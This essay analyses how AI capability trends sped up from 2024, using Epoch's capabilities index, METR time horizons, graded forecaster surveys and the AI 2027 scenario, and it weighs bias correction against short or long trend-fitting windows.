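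The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also rose faster from 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, including 17 that set a new record on release. Epoch AI fitted a line that could bend once to those 17 models. The best fit had its bend on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Resampling gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

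Since then, the pace has been nearly constant. In a later Epoch AI table, the record rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The rate was 14.8 points a year over the first period and 14.9 over the second. A forecast made in August 2025 and fitted only to models released since September 2024 would have predicted the next ten months well.

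METR and the ECI both show an acceleration, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that a shared measurement artefact could explain both accelerations. Both sets of scores come from the same companies' models, and developers may have trained those models harder on work that benchmarks can check automatically.

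Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some support to this concern. It tested eight curves by fitting each to the data up to a past date, predicting later results, and moving the date forward one observation at a time. On the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, curves that allowed for acceleration predicted better than a single straight line. On WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, the straight line predicted best. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change there.

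### How soon a forecaster could have noticed

The first signs of a faster trend in METR's data came in spring 2025. o3 lay above the long-run trend, with a p-value of 0.006, but Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the faster trend because it rested on seven models. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post, calls this early evidence "pretty speculative" and treats the January 2026 table as confirmation. That confirmation is only partly independent, because the later fit reuses some of the earlier models.

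The ECI allows a rougher but more explicit answer. To compare the bent line with a straight one, Epoch AI used the Akaike information criterion, which balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters. With all 17 record-setting models, the evidence favoured the bent line by 13.5 to 1. Applying the same formula to the scores available by earlier dates, with the bend fixed at 8 April 2024, gives the following ratios:

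| Latest model in the fit | Record-setting models | Evidence for a bend |
|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 11 | 0.6 to 1 |
| o3, April 2025 | 13 | 2 to 1 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 15 | 8 to 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 17 | 13.5 to 1 |

Eight months after the bend, a straight line still fit the data slightly better than a bent one. The evidence for the bend became fairly strong only after 16 months. By then, a forecast made in April 2024 at the old pace would have been about 9.5 points too low, or seven months behind.

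A real forecaster would probably have needed longer to detect the bend, because the calculation assumes the forecaster knew where to look and uses scores that Epoch AI computed with results from 2025. But the oldest scores are very noisy (the 90% interval for Gopher, from 2021, runs from 82 to 110), so a test that gave them less weight might have detected the bend sooner.

A forecaster who knew the cause could have changed the forecast as soon as that cause appeared. In Epoch AI's tests, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions for the three accelerating measures, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. But nobody could have drawn the reasoning line until several reasoning models had come out.

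The dates also don't fit this explanation well. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* reports that METR's faster trend began around February or March 2024, but OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, an early reasoning model, until September. Epoch AI, though, puts the change in METR's data in October 2024. In the later Epoch AI table, the best score of a non-reasoning model rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5. GPT-4 may have been unusually good for its time, and the intervals are wide, but progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up too.

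### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, and METR gives it a horizon of 60 minutes. Doubling that every 207 days, the old pace, gives a forecast of 3.2 hours for 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured that model at 12 hours, which the forecast would not have reached until March 2027, so this one forecast was about 13 months behind.

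The same calculation with a doubling time of 131 days is only four months behind, and with 89 days it is about one month ahead. But METR estimated those two doubling times using models released after February 2025, so a forecaster could not have used them then. Even the 207-day fit includes o3, which came out two months after the starting date.

The size of the miss depends heavily on the two measurements:

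| Horizons used | Delay of the 207-day forecast |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 60 min, Opus 12 h | 13 months |
| Opus 15 h, to undo a correction of 20% | 15 months |
| Opus 7 h 11 min, from private tasks only | 8 months |
| Opus 5.3 h, the low end of its interval | 5 months |
| Sonnet 106 min, Opus 5.3 h | None |
| Sonnet 32 min, Opus 66 h | 36 months |

The last two rows combine opposite ends of the two models' 95% intervals. That combination is unlikely because an easy set of tasks raises both horizons together. The second row undoes a correction METR made to its code in March 2026, between the two measurements. The correction made the miss look smaller.

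Starting from one model is another weakness. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a quarter of a doubling below the frontier trend when it came out, 52 days of the delay come from the starting point rather than the pace. The check gives good reason to doubt the 207-day pace, but it yields only one error, so it cannot show how much such errors vary.

A forecaster also can't subtract these 13 months from every forecast. Opus 4.6 is 3.8 doublings from a one-month horizon, or about 26 months at 207 days per doubling, so subtracting 13 months gives a date 13 months after its release. At 89 days per doubling, the same horizon is only 11 months away. This faster rate already includes the correction, and subtracting 13 months again would give a date two months before Opus 4.6 was released.

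### Forecasts made by people

People can notice a new kind of model before it has changed a fitted curve, so their errors might be more stable than the curve's. For the survey of 421 forecasters, Epoch AI published the starting scores at the time of the forecast, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 and the results. In the table below, the starting scores include o3 where its results were known. The last column shows the actual gain as a percentage of the predicted gain, so a figure above 100% means the forecast was too low.

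| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |

On average, the benchmarks gained 15% more than the forecasters predicted, but the standard deviation was 43 percentage points. By the rule for subtracting errors, correcting for a bias this small relative to the spread would take more than eight independent results. The survey has only five results, all from the same year and many from the same models, so the average doesn't justify raising next year's forecasts.

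Forecasts of things other than benchmark scores were also too low in some cases and too high in others. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", and it did.

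More recent data would have improved the revenue forecasts only a little. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was several months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, which closes only about a fifth of the gap, so most of the error came from the growth rate they assumed.

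*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, missed in the opposite direction on most of its measures. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Again the questions differed:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
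- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. A grader's later comment on the site Second Thoughts says that revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
- METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as one central trajectory from the project's own model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory in a published graph, which contained an error.
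- The speed-up of AI research by AI was well behind, mainly because the forecasters lowered their estimate of where it had stood at the start.

The project then used the 65% to correct its next forecast, as the bias rule describes. In the scenario, AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project moved the dates later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expects the growth of computing power and research staff to slow.

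The 65% depends on how the graders combined their results. Averaging over categories gives between 58% and 66%, while the median of the individual predictions is 84%. The graders preferred averaging over categories because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. For an event at the end of 2027, using 58% instead of 84% moves the corrected date by 17 months. All the results come from the same nine months, so they cannot show whether the scenario would be too fast by the same factor in 2026.

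In 2025, a forecaster might have lowered the next forecast for SWE-bench Verified because both the survey and the scenario had been too optimistic about it. That correction would have failed within months, since a leaderboard from April 2026 already listed Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%.

A good record did not guarantee a good next forecast either. Cotra came third in the survey for 2025. On 14 January 2026, she forecast a median 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. She relied mostly on the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her estimate a little in case the recent pace was faster. METR then measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so 24 hours would be right only if the horizon doubled just once more in almost eleven months. Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end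 horizon would exceed 100 hours.

It may never be clear how accurate that forecast was. Globaia lists a METR horizon of roughly 17 hours for April 2026, already above Cotra's 20th percentile, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A central version of the AI 2027 trajectory has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026, several times longer than METR's longest tasks.

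The shortage is worse for general forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. They note that in surveys a year apart, the median expert date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. A careful forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, so repeated moves towards earlier dates would suggest that the old dates were too late. But they would not show how large the remaining error is. The AI Futures Project's dates, by contrast, moved later during 2025.

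One kind of bias may last. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extending trends often works well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but underestimates progress on tasks it can hardly do at all. For example, a 2016 table of important AI capabilities left out programming, mathematics and question answering. The survey results fit this loosely, since forecasts were too high for the benchmark where models were already strong, and too low for two of the three where they scored 35% or less. Five benchmarks are too few to test the idea, and even if it is right, it gives the direction of the error but not its size.

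### Long and short fitting windows

A forecaster who doubts that the bias is stable can drop old data instead of correcting for old errors. A fit to recent models avoids the bias from an earlier pace of progress, but it has fewer points over a shorter span, so chance affects its slope much more.

Suppose that four models a year scatter around the trend by half a doubling. The pace was steady for the first five years of the record and may then have risen by one doubling a year, roughly the difference between doubling every 207 days and every 131. The next table gives the error of a forecast one year ahead, in doublings, excluding future noise. The long window covers the whole record, and the short window covers only the time since the possible change.

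| Time since the possible change | Long window, no change | Long window, real change | Short window, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.26 | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| 1 year | 0.24 | 1.58 | 0.97 |
| 2 years | 0.22 | 1.77 | 0.54 |

Six months after the change, the long window still has the lower expected squared error, even if the forecaster knows the pace has changed. After a year, the short window is better if the probability of a real change is above about 37%. After two years, a probability of 8% is enough. A larger change would favour the short window sooner, and more scatter would favour the long one.

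Averaging the long-window and short-window forecasts can give a smaller error than using either alone. If there is an even chance that the pace changed a year ago, the root-mean-square error is 1.13 doublings for the long window, 0.97 for the short one, and 0.77 for their average. Averaging halves the possible bias and reduces the chance error in the short fit.

Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 shows the effect this would have had. The long-run trend gave her a little under 20 hours. The trend since 2024 on METR's original tasks, a doubling every 109 days, gives about 62 hours when extended from Claude Opus 4.5's original horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The midpoint between the two on a logarithmic scale is 35 hours, which is still far below her later guess of more than 100 hours but closer to it than her original forecast of 24.

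More than two years have passed since the acceleration in 2024. A forecaster of software or mathematics skills would need to be very confident that it was noise to keep using the long window. That confidence is hard to justify given the steady rise of the ECI since then and the long horizons of 2026. The case for the short window is weaker for other kinds of work, where there is almost no comparable record and WeirdML shows no change.

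The faster progress that METR found inside Anthropic in October 2026 may be the start of another change in the trend. If the public frontier has also sped up, only a few months of releases reflect the faster pace, and a line fitted to those models alone would probably forecast less accurately than one that starts in 2024.
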